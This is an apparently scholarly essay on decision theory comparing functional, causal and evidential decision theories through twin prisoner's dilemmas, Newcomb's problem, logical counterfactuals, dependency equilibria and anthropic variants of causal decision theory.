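Steps 2 and 3 of Rose's calculation contain a hidden problem. A function necessarily gives the output it does. If F outputs "cooperate" for Rose's inputs, it is as impossible for F to output "defect" as for 2 + 2 to equal 5, yet she has to work out what would happen if F did output "defect". Statements about what would follow if a logical or mathematical falsehood were true are called *logical counterfactuals*. The commenter who said that Carlsmith's programs could not have acted otherwise was raising the same difficulty, and every recommendation of FDT depends on resolving it.

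Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operation that takes any logical sentence and gives the agent's probabilities on the supposition that it is true, but they admit that it is unclear how to define one. Instead, they require the agent to start with a graph that already shows what depends on the function. CDT needs a graph too, but Pearl has explained how to find causal arrows by observation and experiment. Nobody has done this for the arrows FDT adds, which Yudkowsky and Soares call perhaps the largest open problem in the theory. Rose therefore cannot use the formula to show that her choice settles her twin's, because she already assumes this when she draws an arrow from F to her twin's act.

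Schwarz, who had refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, doubts that anyone can make sense of these suppositions. His first worry, which the commenter also raised, is that anything follows from an impossible supposition if one reasons from it as mathematicians do in a proof by contradiction.

Schwarz's second worry is that Rose's imagined beliefs may break the laws of probability. While imagining the impossible output, she presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic. But basic arithmetic may imply what F really outputs, in which case she would be certain of the premises while denying something that follows from them. Schwarz also asks whether F's outputs for other problems stay fixed. If they do not, FDT might recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

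Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people manage such reasoning in practice. Mathematicians can reason about a conjecture without knowing whether it or its negation is contradictory, and people have some grasp of how others' predictions about them would change if they behaved differently. This reply helps while Rose is still deliberating, because she does not yet know what F outputs. But a mathematician asks what to believe if the conjecture turns out to be true, which is closer to conditional probability, as in EDT, than to an intervention on a function.

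Abram Demski, a defender of FDT, makes a similar concession in a reply to the philosopher Will MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He points to *logical induction*, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims without being certain of everything one's beliefs imply. It partly addresses Schwarz's second worry. But Demski says that so far it has yielded only a kind of evidential conditional, which agrees with FDT in some problems and not in others. He says the difficulty with logical counterfactuals would seem damning if any other approach could avoid it.

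Demski thinks none can. He argued that physics is mathematics, so CDT's suppositions about physical events must also be suppositions about mathematics. Another commenter objected that one can describe a physical system mathematically and ask what would happen if its state suddenly changed, without supposing anything mathematically false. Demski then withdrew the argument as it stood.

Schwarz wonders why Rose does not avoid impossibilities by supposing something more modest, such as that she is the kind of agent who defects in this game, since such agents are possible. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function from her actual one. But a predictor who models her is modelling her actual function. For the prediction to match her imagined choice, she must also imagine the predictor behaving as if that function had a different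 output, so she is again supposing something impossible. Similarly, if Rose imagines only that *she* is a different kind of agent, that gives no reason why her twin would be different too.

Supposing something about FDT in general creates its own problem, which Schwarz illustrates with a man deciding whether to have children. The man knows that having them would make him miserable, but he values existing, even miserably. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended childlessness, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having children. He ends up miserable for the sake of a birth that has already happened. An agent who considers every place where her decision procedure runs must include any ancestors who used it, as well as her twin.

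### When do two systems run the same function?

Even with a complete theory of logical counterfactuals, Rose would still have to establish that her twin computes the same function as she does. MacAskill argues that there may be no fact of the matter about whether it does. Suppose a foreign calculator works like ours, except that it puts a minus sign in front of answers we would expect to be positive and leaves it off answers we would expect to be negative. If the minus sign means the same thing in that country as it does here, the calculator works out the sum and then reverses the sign, so it computes a different function. If the sign means the opposite there, the calculator computes the same function in a different notation. MacAskill says that physically there are just two devices, and whether they run the same algorithm depends on how we interpret their displays.

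One commenter replied that this does not matter, because anyone can translate one calculator's answers into the other's. The payoffs suggest which translation Rose should use. In the version of the game with caps, she cares whether her twin's cap arrives, however her twin's button is labeled.

This answer works for two devices already known to be calculators. MacAskill's broader worry is that, on most accounts of computation, a physical process runs many algorithms at once, because there are many ways to match physical states to steps in a calculation. Part of the American economy might happen to match FDT's procedure. Then if the procedure had a different output, the economy would be different too, and Rose would have to consider that when deciding about a cap. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account of computation must exclude such matches, and says he needs one anyway because he thinks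 whether an organism is suffering depends on which computations it performs. But FDT still needs such an account, even if other theories need one too.

MacAskill also points out that a predictor need not run anything like the chooser's algorithm. It might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. FDT would then seem to recommend taking both, which MacAskill thinks abandons the intuition that made the theory attractive. Several commenters accept the recommendation, since an English chooser cannot become Scottish by taking only one box. Demski suggests there could still be a weak link between choice and prediction. For example, a tenth of Scots might have grown up with a fairy tale that influences how they choose. A Scottish chooser who grew up with it and imagines choosing differently should imagine that tenth choosing differently too, which would slightly change what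 the predictor expects of Scots.

That suggestion bears on MacAskill's complaint that FDT makes tiny differences matter too much. Imagine a physical process that inclines people to take one box and also puts a million dollars in it. FDT treats the process like the parasite and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose the process works through an observer, who uses it to tell what the chooser will do and fills the box accordingly. If the observer barely understands what they are doing, FDT still recommends both boxes. Once the observer is sophisticated enough to count as modelling the chooser's procedure, FDT suddenly recommends one box.

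One commenter answered that gradual changes often lead to sudden switches. If the more expensive of two hotels slowly lowers its price, at some point you will change your booking, but by then you hardly care which hotel you stay in. In MacAskill's example, by contrast, the value of taking one box can jump by hundreds of thousands of dollars if the observer's prediction either depends on the chooser's procedure or does not, with nothing in between. To avoid the jump, FDT needs dependence that comes in degrees, as in Demski's fairy tale. Demski also points out that CDT's recommendation switches at some point as an agent gradually changes her mind about what causes what. An agent who is unsure which graph is right can average over the possibilities, which makes the values change smoothly. Averaging does not help an agent who knows that the other procedure is very similar to hers but not the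 same.

### Near-copies

Levinstein and Soares say that Rose's twin will match her because the twin runs "a close approximation" of her algorithm. They acknowledge that FDT needs a theory of similarity between algorithms and that no full theory exists. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that, as FDT stands, an approximation is not enough for it to recommend cooperation.

Real agents cannot carry out an ideal decision theory exactly. They estimate and take shortcuts, and two agents will rarely do so in exactly the same way. Suppose Rose and Bill both approximate FDT. The graph then has a node for the ideal theory, with arrows to separate nodes for Rose's procedure and Bill's. When Rose intervenes on her own procedure, her act changes, but no arrow leads from her procedure to Bill's. She has to hold his act fixed, so she defects, as she would under CDT.

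Conditional probabilities preserve the link. Suppose each player does what the ideal theory recommends 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, and Rose initially thinks the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend either act. The chance that their acts match is 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5 per cent. If Rose conditions on her procedure's output, cooperating is worth 0.905 × 2 = 1.81 and defecting is worth 0.095 × 3 + 0.905 × 1 = 1.19. If she intervenes on it, defecting is better by 1. The post therefore recommends a version of FDT that uses conditional probabilities. It claims only that they suit anyone who wants to cooperate with similar players, not that they are better by some neutral standard.

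Rose and Bill might, by chance, be running exactly the same procedure, but the post argues that this is too improbable to matter because there are probably infinitely many ways to approximate a theory. Whether the probability is too low depends on the payoffs. Cooperating lowers Rose's payoff by 1 and raises it by 2 if the procedures are the same, so she needs a probability above one half. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, cooperating costs $1,000 and can gain $1,000,000, so any probability above one in a thousand is enough. Two people are unlikely to reach even that threshold, but two runs of the same program might.

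A better objection is that imperfect agents can still follow the ideal theory in easy cases. Two chess programs of very different strength will both find a checkmate in one move, and the prisoner's dilemma may be similarly easy. The post answers that the two agents would have to agree exactly on which cases count as easy, because it treats each node as a table of what to do in every situation. This requirement seems stricter than necessary, since FDT's formula concerns the output for only one set of inputs. But those inputs include everything the agent believes. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* points out that an FDT agent considers only what the theory recommends to agents with exactly her prior beliefs, graph and history of observations. If Bill's cell has a different number on the door, his inputs differ from Rose's, so her intervention does not affect his decision unless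 a further arrow connects them.

Yudkowsky and Soares evidently want a looser link than this. In one of their examples, an agent who hates exercise goes to the gym this week because she will face a similar decision next week and will presumably decide the same way. She will have made different observations by then. They say only that the two decisions must have "no relevant differences", and do not explain what makes a difference relevant.

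The direction of copying can also matter. If Bill's procedure takes Rose's output and adds some noise, an arrow runs from her procedure to his, and she has a reason to cooperate. The post argues that two agents who approximate FDT separately could not get a similar result by each reasoning as if they were setting the output of the ideal theory. Each would expect the other to cooperate and would defect to take advantage. The post acknowledges that it has no formal version of this argument.

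A commenter on the post thought it took the nodes too seriously. On this view, a graph is a practical tool, and agents may draw it differently depending on what they care about. Rose could then use a single node for both procedures, and FDT would recommend cooperating. But she would need a reason to merge them. If her reason is that the two procedures usually give the same answer, she is justifying the arrow by correlation, and FDT can no longer distinguish dependence from correlation.

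### Who does the controlling?

Even with exact copies, it is not obvious whether an agent controls the shared algorithm or the algorithm controls the agent. Discussing his imagined stag hunt with Carlsmith, Soares said that the shared calculation controls both hunters and that neither hunter controls the other. Levinstein and Soares instead write that you control your own algorithm because you are free to cooperate or defect, and that you therefore also control your twin's, which is the same algorithm.

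Yudkowsky and Soares think that CDT has the same problem. A deterministic agent can perform only one act, yet CDT has her compare worlds in which she acts differently. They argue that if determinism does not stop her from controlling her act, a function's having only one possible output should not stop her from controlling it. This is a good reply to the claim that control requires more than one possible outcome. But the two cases still differ, because a world in which Rose's hand moves differently is possible, even if it needs a different past or a broken law of nature, while a world in which F has a different output for the same inputs is impossible.

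*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* suggests that FDT's cooperation comes from a view about what an agent is. If "you" are every exact physical copy of you, regardless of location, then even a follower of CDT would cooperate with an exact copy, since if she cooperates, so does "she" in the other room. Painting one room a slightly different colour would make them two agents, and cooperation would end. FDT identifies the agent with the algorithm instead of the physical copy, which allows more differences between the two bodies but still requires the algorithms to be identical.

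If Rose is the algorithm, only one agent is choosing, as when Soares uses "you" to refer to every copy at once. If she is a person who runs the algorithm, the function is a common source of both choices, much as the parasite is a common source of the petting and the symptoms. FDT's supporters need a reason to treat the function differently from the parasite. The best one available is that Rose's deliberation computes the function's output as well as revealing it, whereas thinking about kittens does not compute whether someone has the parasite.

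A causalist can accept this and still say that Rose's computation produces only her own answer, while her twin's produces the other. The two answers agree because of a mathematical fact that neither Rose nor her twin influences. FDT's supporters then have to claim that computing the function's output in one place counts as settling it everywhere. This is close to Leslie's claim that the traveller ensures the double's throw. But FDT better explains why the relation runs both ways, since each act depends on the same function and neither depends on the other.

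## Attempts to make the link causal

Under CDT, Rose defects because her choice has no effect on her twin's. If there were such an effect, CDT would favour cooperation, and she would not need EDT or a function whose output determines both players' choices. Some theorists have therefore kept CDT and looked for such an effect. They have revised the concept of a cause, included more of the agent in the causal model, or changed what Rose believes about which of the two players she is.

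### Defining causes by what is worth doing

In *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, Price and Liu (2018) propose *subjectivism* about causation, the view that to believe an act causes an outcome is to treat the act as a way of getting it. An act usually causes an outcome exactly when people who want the outcome have a reason to perform the act. Most philosophers would say that the act is worth performing because it causes the outcome, but Price and Liu reverse this explanation. If they are right, and if it is rational to take one box in Newcomb's problem, then taking one box counts as a cause of the million, and CDT recommends it too.

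Price and Liu's main example comes from the philosopher Michael Dummett. In 1954 he imagined finding that envelopes never contained a bill if he said "Click!" before opening them, and that there was no ordinary explanation he could discover. Dummett thought it would be rational to keep saying the word, even though any bill would already be in the envelope. He called the link "quasi-causal", 37 years before Leslie's article, but by 1964 he was writing of backwards causation instead. Price and Liu turn the story into a Newcomb problem by supposing that saying "Click!" costs two pence, so that Dummett saves two pence by keeping quiet whether or not the envelope contains a bill.

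A causalist will object that the word has no effect on the envelope, but she needs a reason. If her reason is that causes never come after their effects, she has to explain why that should stop anyone from using a word that reliably keeps bills away. If her reason is that paying for the word is irrational, she cannot use CDT to show this, because CDT needs the causal facts first. Counterfactuals do not help her, because the two sides also disagree about whether a bill would have come if Dummett had kept quiet.

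Subjectivism seems to get the order of explanation backwards. Nancy Cartwright argued in 1979 that we need causal laws to tell effective strategies from ineffective ones. On her view, people should give up a lucky charm because it does nothing. It would be odd to explain the charm's lack of effect by the fact that people should give it up. In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) anticipates the related complaint that his proposal is a verbal trick, since renaming an act cannot make it rational.

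He replies by comparing causation with chance. Lewis, a firm two-boxer, was a subjectivist about chance. He held that something counts as a chance only if knowing about it could guide how confident people should be. He also allowed exceptions where chance should not guide confidence. If a trustworthy crystal ball shows that a fair coin will land tails, you should bet on tails despite the chance. The philosopher Ned Hall would say instead that the coin's chance of landing tails was not one half. Lewis and Hall disagree about what to call a chance, but both would bet on tails, and neither would bet on heads at even odds just because the coin is fair. Price and Liu think that two-boxers make the equivalent mistake about causation. In their view, we can say either that CDT has exceptions or that the chooser causes the million, and the chooser should take one box in both cases.

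Given this comparison, Lewis should explain why he treated causation differently from chance. He could have answered that the crystal ball shows tails however you bet, while Rose's evidence about her twin varies with her own choice, and causalists refuse to act on evidence of that kind.

Subjectivism treats only some correlations as causal. In the smoking story, people who give up smoking to avoid cancer get it just as often as smokers do, and they miss out on the pleasure of smoking. Price and Liu therefore ask who does better in the long run, and insist on answering without assuming what causes what. One-boxers and twins who cooperate do better.

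However, the answer can depend on which players we compare. In Wells's game with the cheque and the light, among players who saw the light on, those who pay for the box do better than those who take it free. The same is true among players who saw the light off. But across all players, those who pay end up 3,000 dollars worse off on average. It is hard to decide which comparison matters without asking what affects what.

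Even where the long-run results are clear, subjectivism gives Rose no new reason to cooperate, because she has to know that cooperating is rational before she can call it a cause.

### Deciding before the forecast

In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (2003), Spohn keeps the ordinary concept of a cause but changes the causal model. He had defended two-boxing for more than twenty years before he changed his mind.

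Standard models give the agent's act no causes, because the agent is free to choose it. Spohn points out that agents can think about why they act, and that a rational agent acts because of what she believes and wants when she decides. He calls this state her *decision situation* and adds it to the graph. The result is *reflexive decision theory*, in which the decision situation causes the act and may have other effects.

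Spohn illustrates this with the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A neuroscientist offers you 10,000 dollars if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day that would make you sick for three hours. A brain scan will reveal whether you have the intention, and if you do, she will pay you shortly after midnight. By noon you will have no reason to drink, and since you can foresee this, it seems impossible to form the intention. In Spohn's graph, your decision today causes both the result of the scan and what you do tomorrow. Deciding to drink therefore brings you 10,000 dollars and three hours of sickness, while deciding not to drink brings you neither. If you would accept the sickness for the money, you should decide to drink, and then do so without reconsidering.

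If the chooser in Newcomb's problem decides before the predictor makes the forecast, and the decision influences the forecast, CDT recommends deciding on one box because that decision causes the forecast. Ellery Eells had earlier drawn a different graph, in which a prior factor causes both the decision and the forecast. The decision does not influence the forecast in this graph, so CDT favours two boxes. The smoking story always has Eells's structure, because deciding whether to smoke does not cause the lesion.

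So the recommendation depends on when the chooser decides, and Spohn thinks this is partly up to the chooser. Someone standing in front of the boxes can regard the decision as already made and carry it out. An imaginary opponent in Spohn's paper asks how people can have decided about a problem they have never considered. Spohn answers that a decision need not be a mental event, and that people can discover that their rationality already commits them to taking one box. But a two-boxer thinks rationality requires taking both boxes, and so would expect to discover a commitment to that.

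Spohn agrees that the chooser can still reconsider in front of the boxes. He holds that when the best decision and the best act differ, it is rational to make the best decision and stick to it. A causalist will reply that anyone who can still reconsider has another decision to make, which comes too late to influence the forecast.

### Cooperation as a dependency equilibrium

To extend the idea to two players, Spohn defines the dependency equilibria that Bonanno mentions in defending Rose's belief that Bill will match her. He starts with a joint probability distribution, which gives the probability of each of the four outcomes. From this, Rose can work out how likely Bill is to cooperate given each of her own acts, and so what she can expect from each act. The distribution is a *dependency equilibrium* if every act that either player might perform has the highest expected payoff of this conditional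 kind. For Rose, this means that for every act *a* with a probability above zero, and every alternative *a′*,

Σ_b P(b | a) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ_b P(b | a′) × u(a′, b)

where *b* runs over Bill's acts. The same must hold for Bill. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, Rose uses the same probabilities for Bill's acts whatever she does.

If both players are certain to cooperate, there is a gap in the definition, because we cannot calculate probabilities conditional on an act whose own probability is zero. Spohn fills the gap by approaching certainty through distributions that give every outcome at least a small probability, such as this one:

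| | Bill cooperates | Bill defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose cooperates** | 0.9898 | 0.0001 |
| **Rose defects** | 0.0001 | 0.0100 |

If Rose cooperates, Bill almost certainly does too, and her expected payoff is about 2. If she defects, Bill defects with 99 per cent probability, and her expected payoff is about 1.02. As the probability of joint defection shrinks towards zero, and the probability of a mismatch shrinks even faster, these payoffs approach 2 and 1. Joint cooperation is therefore a dependency equilibrium of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

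Joint defection is also a dependency equilibrium, because every Nash equilibrium is one. There are mixed equilibria too. In one, the players both cooperate with probability 0.375, both defect with probability 0.375, and mismatch in each of the two possible ways with probability 0.125. Each player is then 75 per cent likely to match the other, and cooperating and defecting are both worth 1.5. No dependency equilibrium gives either player more than joint cooperation does, but Rose cannot tell from the definition alone which one she is in.

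Robert Aumann's *correlated equilibrium* also allows the players' acts to depend on each other. A mediator might pick a pair of acts at random and tell each player only their own act. But Aumann assumes that one player's disobedience doesn't change what the other does, so the only correlated equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is joint defection. In Spohn's definition, the link still holds when a player considers a different act.

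Making the link causal seems to require a causal loop, in which Rose's act causes Bill's and Bill's causes Rose's. Spohn avoids the loop by noting that if we leave a common cause out of a causal graph, its effects will still vary together, and one may appear to cause another. Without the parasite in the graph, for example, petting kittens would seem to cause the symptoms. The apparent influence between the two acts may likewise come from something earlier that influences both. Spohn proposes that the players' decision situations influence each other. He treats each situation as lasting for some time, so that influence can pass back and forth before either player acts.

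The opponent in his dialogue asks how this could happen between prisoners in separate cells, and then why an entangled player should not break the entanglement and gain by defecting. Spohn calls the second question "the hardest question of all". He says that a chooser who abandons a commitment to take one box loses by it, but a prisoner who abandons a commitment to cooperate seems to harm only the other prisoner. He suggests that breaking a joint commitment might still be irrational, but does not show why. In the end he insists only that the players may view their situations as entangled, and that cooperating is rational if they do.

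His account fits Rose and her perfect twin even less well. Neither influences the other while they deliberate. Their link is whatever made them alike, which came before either decided. This is the structure of Eells's graph, in which CDT favours defection. The account would fit better if Rose had decided before she and her twin separated, but ordinary CDT already recommends committing to cooperation at that stage.

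### Intervening on a decision rule

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) also adds a node for what produces an act. In a *mechanised* graph, every ordinary variable has a mechanism that determines how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism for a decision is the agent's *decision rule*. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the chooser's rule to the act, and another path runs from the rule, through the mechanism for the forecast, to the forecast.

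As before, a follower of CDT intervenes on the act, and a follower of FDT intervenes on what lies behind the act, which is now the rule. A follower of EDT conditions on the act instead of intervening. The act is evidence about the rule and, through the rule, about the forecast.

On this account, FDT differs from CDT by choosing a rule instead of an act and by using a different notion of causation. MacDermott and colleagues separate the two differences by considering *updateless CDT*, under which the agent keeps the ordinary notion of causation but picks the best rule without considering anything she has observed.

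Another test of the theories is a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor puts a million dollars in one box only if it predicts that the chooser would take only that box after seeing the money inside.

| | What the agent does | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | Conditions on the act | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
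| **CDT** | Intervenes on the act | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| **Updateless CDT** | Intervenes on the rule, with physical causation | One box | One box | Defect |
| **FDT** | Intervenes on the rule, with logical causation | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Followers of EDT take both transparent boxes because, once they can see the million, their choice gives them no further evidence about it. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, they can expect $11,000. They could have expected $990,010 by committing in advance to leave the thousand whenever they saw the million.

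Choosing a rule therefore justifies one-boxing under a causal theory, because the forecast depends causally on the rule. But it does not justify cooperating with a twin. If two programs have the same source code, the code is a common cause of both their rules, and physically altering the rule in one machine does not change the rule in the other. For Rose to cooperate, her graph needs an arrow from her rule to her twin's. MacDermott and colleagues call this *logical* causation, and explain it as changing how the source code behaves everywhere at once. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, they leave open how to discover such arrows.

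In June 2026, Sjölander added a way to measure how much the node behind the act matters. His model is a set of equations, each giving one variable as a function of its causes and a random term. One variable is the decision theory the agent follows, which can influence the forecast. He asks how people would fare on average if a policymaker could make them all adopt a particular theory, perhaps through education.

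Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-box forecast would be higher if everyone followed CDT than if everyone followed EDT. Assume that people's beliefs are correct and that the predictor is accurate enough for followers of EDT to take one box. Followers of CDT always gain the thousand dollars, but they miss out on the million more often, by a proportion Δ. On average, they do better than followers of EDT by

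1,000 − Δ × 1,000,000

dollars, which is positive only if Δ is less than 0.001.

A predictor's accuracy does not determine Δ. A predictor that goes by people's age, sex and education might be right about most of them, but changing their decision theory would not change these facts or the forecasts based on them. Δ would then be zero, and followers of CDT would do better by 1,000 dollars. A predictor that monitors eye movements or brain activity might detect the change. So whether the chooser's way of deciding influences the forecast is, at least in part, an empirical question. A causalist can accept either answer and still take both boxes, because the question concerns the effect of having followed a theory all along, not the effect of the choice.

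Sjölander leaves interactions between agents to future research, and his measure would not transfer easily to the twins. If a policymaker made everybody cooperate, even strangers would get 2 each instead of 1, but that would not show that any player's choice affected another's.

### Perhaps I am the copy

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, change the agent's belief about where it is. Suppose Newcomb's predictor works by simulating the chooser, as Leslie's Professor Laplace does. The simulated chooser also seems to be facing two boxes, so the chooser cannot be sure of being the real one. A real chooser loses 1,000 dollars by taking one box. A simulated chooser who takes one box causes the predictor to put a million in the real one. If the two possibilities are equally likely, taking one box is better by

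0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500 dollars.

Under CDT, the chooser should take one box whenever the probability of being simulated is above 1 in 1,001. In Spohn's account, a single decision influences both the act and the forecast, whereas a chooser who might be simulated influences only one and does not know which.

The calculation is more complicated if the predictor is less accurate. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin, fills the box at random on heads, and simulates the chooser and acts on the result on tails. It is right 75 per cent of the time. There is one chooser if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, and philosophers disagree about how to assign the probabilities. *Halfers* think that facing the boxes is no evidence about the coin, so they keep the probability of tails at one half and divide it equally between the real and simulated choosers. This makes the probability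 of being simulated a quarter. *Thirders* treat the three possible choosers as equally likely, which makes it a third. CDT recommends taking one box on both views, because doing so is better by 249,250 dollars for halfers and by about 332,667 for thirders.

Rose can reason similarly if she thinks she is equally likely to be Rose or the twin. Cooperating lowers Rose's payoff by 1 if the player is Rose and raises it by 2 if the player is the twin. Rose gains 0.5 on average, so CDT recommends cooperation. But this calculation counts Rose's payoff even if the player is the twin. If the player instead wants the best for whichever of the two she is, cooperating lowers her own payoff by 1 in either case, and she should defect. Cooper and colleagues use the original agent's payoff throughout. That may be reasonable for a simulation that exists only to inform a predictor, but Rose's twin has her own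 payoff to care about.

Cooper and colleagues compare CDT's recommendations with the best *advance policy*. A policy specifies how likely the agent is to perform each act, and the best advance policy is the one she would have wanted to commit to beforehand, given how she expects the other players' behaviour to vary with it. This is EDT's standard, because it counts every way in which the others' behaviour varies with the agent's policy. Cooper and colleagues prove that CDT, with suitable beliefs about which player one is, always permits the best advance policy, provided that the others' behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's. The agent gives more weight to being a player whose behaviour responds more strongly to hers, and nobody has to run an actual simulation.

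CDT permits a policy exactly when no slight shift towards any act would raise the agent's expected payoff, calculated in advance. If Rose and her perfect twin each cooperate with probability *p*, each has an expected payoff of 1 + *p*. If *p* is below 1, a slight shift towards cooperation raises this payoff, so CDT permits only cooperating with certainty.

Other games have less tidy results. In one of the paper's examples, Dorothea plays against her twin Theodora, who has to choose twice and forgets her first choice before making the second. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 5 if she alone defects, 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect and 0 if she alone cooperates. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

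1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

Theodora would behave this way if, each time, she ran three simulations of Dorothea and then, with probability 5/6, did what most of them did. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea assigns a probability of 6/7 to being simulated.

CDT then permits three policies. Dorothea can always defect, which is worth about 2.08 in advance, or cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, which is worth 2.19 and is the best policy. She can also cooperate with a probability of about 0.36, which is worth 1.68 and is the worst. CDT permits the worst policy because a slight shift makes almost no difference at the lowest point of a smooth curve, just as at the highest. The theorem therefore guarantees that CDT permits the best policy, but not that someone who follows CDT will choose it.

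The guarantee also fails if the others' behaviour can change abruptly, for example if another player cooperates only when the agent is certain to cooperate. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one such problem, no reasonable beliefs about which player one is would make CDT permit the best policy. They count beliefs as reasonable only if they give some probability to being each exact copy that may exist, and none to being in a situation that has no chance of arising.

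Even in smooth cases, the beliefs can be strange. If the twins wear shoes of different colours, and each knows which colour is hers, Rose can tell which twin she is by looking down. Ordinary CDT then favours defection. To preserve cooperation, Cooper and colleagues allow an agent to give some probability to being a player who sees something different from what she sees. Rose would have to doubt what she sees only because her twin's choice varies with hers. Under EDT, she could act on that correlation directly, without doubting what she sees.

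## Does quasi-causation reduce to evidential decision theory?

Leslie thinks Rose should cooperate with a replica because it will probably act as she does. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends cooperating for what seems to be the same reason, and expresses that reason in a formula. If the reasons are the same, "quasi-causation" is only another name for a correlation that EDT already takes into account.

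### The collapse argument

The suspicion can be put as an argument in three premises.

1. The strength of the quasi-causal link between Rose's act and Bill's depends on how probable Bill's act is given hers.
2. In choosing, Rose should weigh the possible outcomes by the strength of that link.
3. To weigh outcomes by their probability given an act is to use EDT's formula.
4. So to choose by quasi-causation is to follow EDT.

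Leslie comes close to stating premise 1 himself. He imagines one computer that fails to match you 8 per cent of the time because its voltage fluctuates, and another that fails equally often because its model of you is crude. He sees no significant difference between them for your choice, so only the failure rate matters. He also accepts something like premise 2, and he takes his threshold for cooperating from Lewis's formula, which is EDT's.

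Under EDT, Rose's choice depends on the *correlation gap*, which is the probability that Bill cooperates given that she does, minus the probability that he cooperates given that she defects. If these probabilities are *x* and *y*, cooperating is worth 2*x* and defecting is worth 1 + 2*y*, so she should cooperate when *x* − *y* is above 0.5. A replica that matches her 92 per cent of the time, whichever act she chooses, gives a gap of 0.84.

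A defender of Leslie can reply that premise 1 confuses a fact with the evidence for it. On Leslie's account, the traveller ensures the double's throw even without knowing that the double exists. This difference in meaning is real, but it may not affect what anyone should do, because Rose can only act on what she believes. If her confidence that Bill would cooperate if she did always equals the probability of his cooperating given that she does, she should do the same thing on either notion. The defender needs cases in which that confidence and that probability differ.

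### Leslie's restriction

Leslie limits what an act can quasi-cause, which suggests cases where quasi-causation and evidential decision theory (EDT) differ. His example of two people who take the same dose of aspirin for opposite reasons is not such a case. If their acts match by coincidence, neither act is evidence of the other, so a follower of EDT will also ignore the match.

Leslie's other example is more useful. Suppose a gene inclines people to smoke and also gives them a dreadful disease, which smoking does nothing to cause. Leslie says you may quasi-cause your identical twin to smoke by smoking yourself, but not to have the gene or develop the disease. Quasi-causation links behaviour that arises from shared factors but never extends to the factors themselves.

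This is a version of the *smoking lesion problem*, which has the same structure as the story of the kitten and the parasite. In the version in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, you slightly prefer to smoke and strongly prefer not to get cancer. Nearly everyone agrees that you should smoke, but plain EDT seems to imply that you shouldn't.

Some invented numbers show that Leslie's restriction produces a rule of its own. Suppose Rose has an identical twin sister, carriers of the gene always smoke and fall ill, and other people do neither. Rose gains 1 by smoking, loses 10 if she falls ill, and loses *c* if her sister smokes, because the smoke drifts through the wall. Compared with abstaining, smoking is worth

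- 1 by CDT, which counts only the pleasure;
- 1 − *c* by Leslie's restricted rule, which also counts her sister's smoking;
- 1 − *c* − 10 by EDT, which counts the disease as well.

Under Leslie's rule, Rose should smoke if *c* is 0.5, as in CDT, and should not smoke if *c* is 2, as in EDT.

However, the boundary between behaviour and underlying factors is hard to draw. Leslie allows that one marble's bounce can quasi-cause another's. If a bounce is behaviour, a lung's growing a tumour might be too, and sisters with the same gene would match in that as well. He has to rule out a link between one sister's smoking and the other's disease, so it might be better to say that an act quasi-causes only acts of the same kind. That fits his stories about replicas, but a follower of EDT can still ask why the resemblance should matter, and why a sign that my twin will cooperate gives me a reason to act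 when an equally reliable sign that I am healthy does not.

### The tickle defence

Some evidential theorists argue that EDT permits smoking without any such restriction. Their argument, the *tickle defence*, takes its name from an imagined tickle in the little finger that you feel exactly when the predictor has filled the box. Once you feel it, your choice gives you no further evidence about the money.

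Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent always knows her own beliefs and desires, and that this knowledge plays the same role. Khan (2023) sets out the reasoning for the smoking gene case in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*. Let T be a full description of what the agent believes and wants.

1. The gene can influence her act only through her beliefs and desires. Given T, she is therefore equally likely to smoke with the gene or without it.
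2. She knows T. So, by her own lights, having the gene makes her no more likely to smoke.
3. Independence runs both ways, so smoking makes her no more likely to have the gene.
4. The gene was the only link between smoking and the disease, so smoking is no longer evidence of the disease.

Suppose Rose notices that she craves cigarettes, and that 90 per cent of people with this craving have the gene, whether or not they smoke. Leaving her sister aside, smoking is now worth 1 − 9 = −8 and abstaining is worth −9. The craving is evidence that she has the gene, but smoking adds no further evidence, so EDT favours smoking.

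If this is right, it removes one difference between EDT and Leslie's rule and strengthens the collapse argument. Leslie would not need to forbid links to genes, because an agent who knew her own desires would find no such links in her evidence.

But the defence might also remove the correlation between twins. Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, thought it would. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) quotes him as saying that a prisoner who has finished deliberating already knows nearly as much about the other prisoner's choice as he will after acting. His own act then gives him almost no new evidence about that choice, so EDT favours defecting, while quasi-causation favours cooperating.

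Arif Ahmed, a well-known defender of EDT, disagrees in a reply that Neal quotes. If two prisoners share a craving for money, each can notice the craving before choosing, and the tickle defence applies. But they may instead share a way of deliberating whose outcome depends partly on chance. Alice could then know her initial desires, or her leanings halfway through, without knowing how the process will end. She finds out only by deciding, so her decision is still evidence about her partner's. On this view, a follower of EDT both smokes and cooperates, as Leslie would advise.

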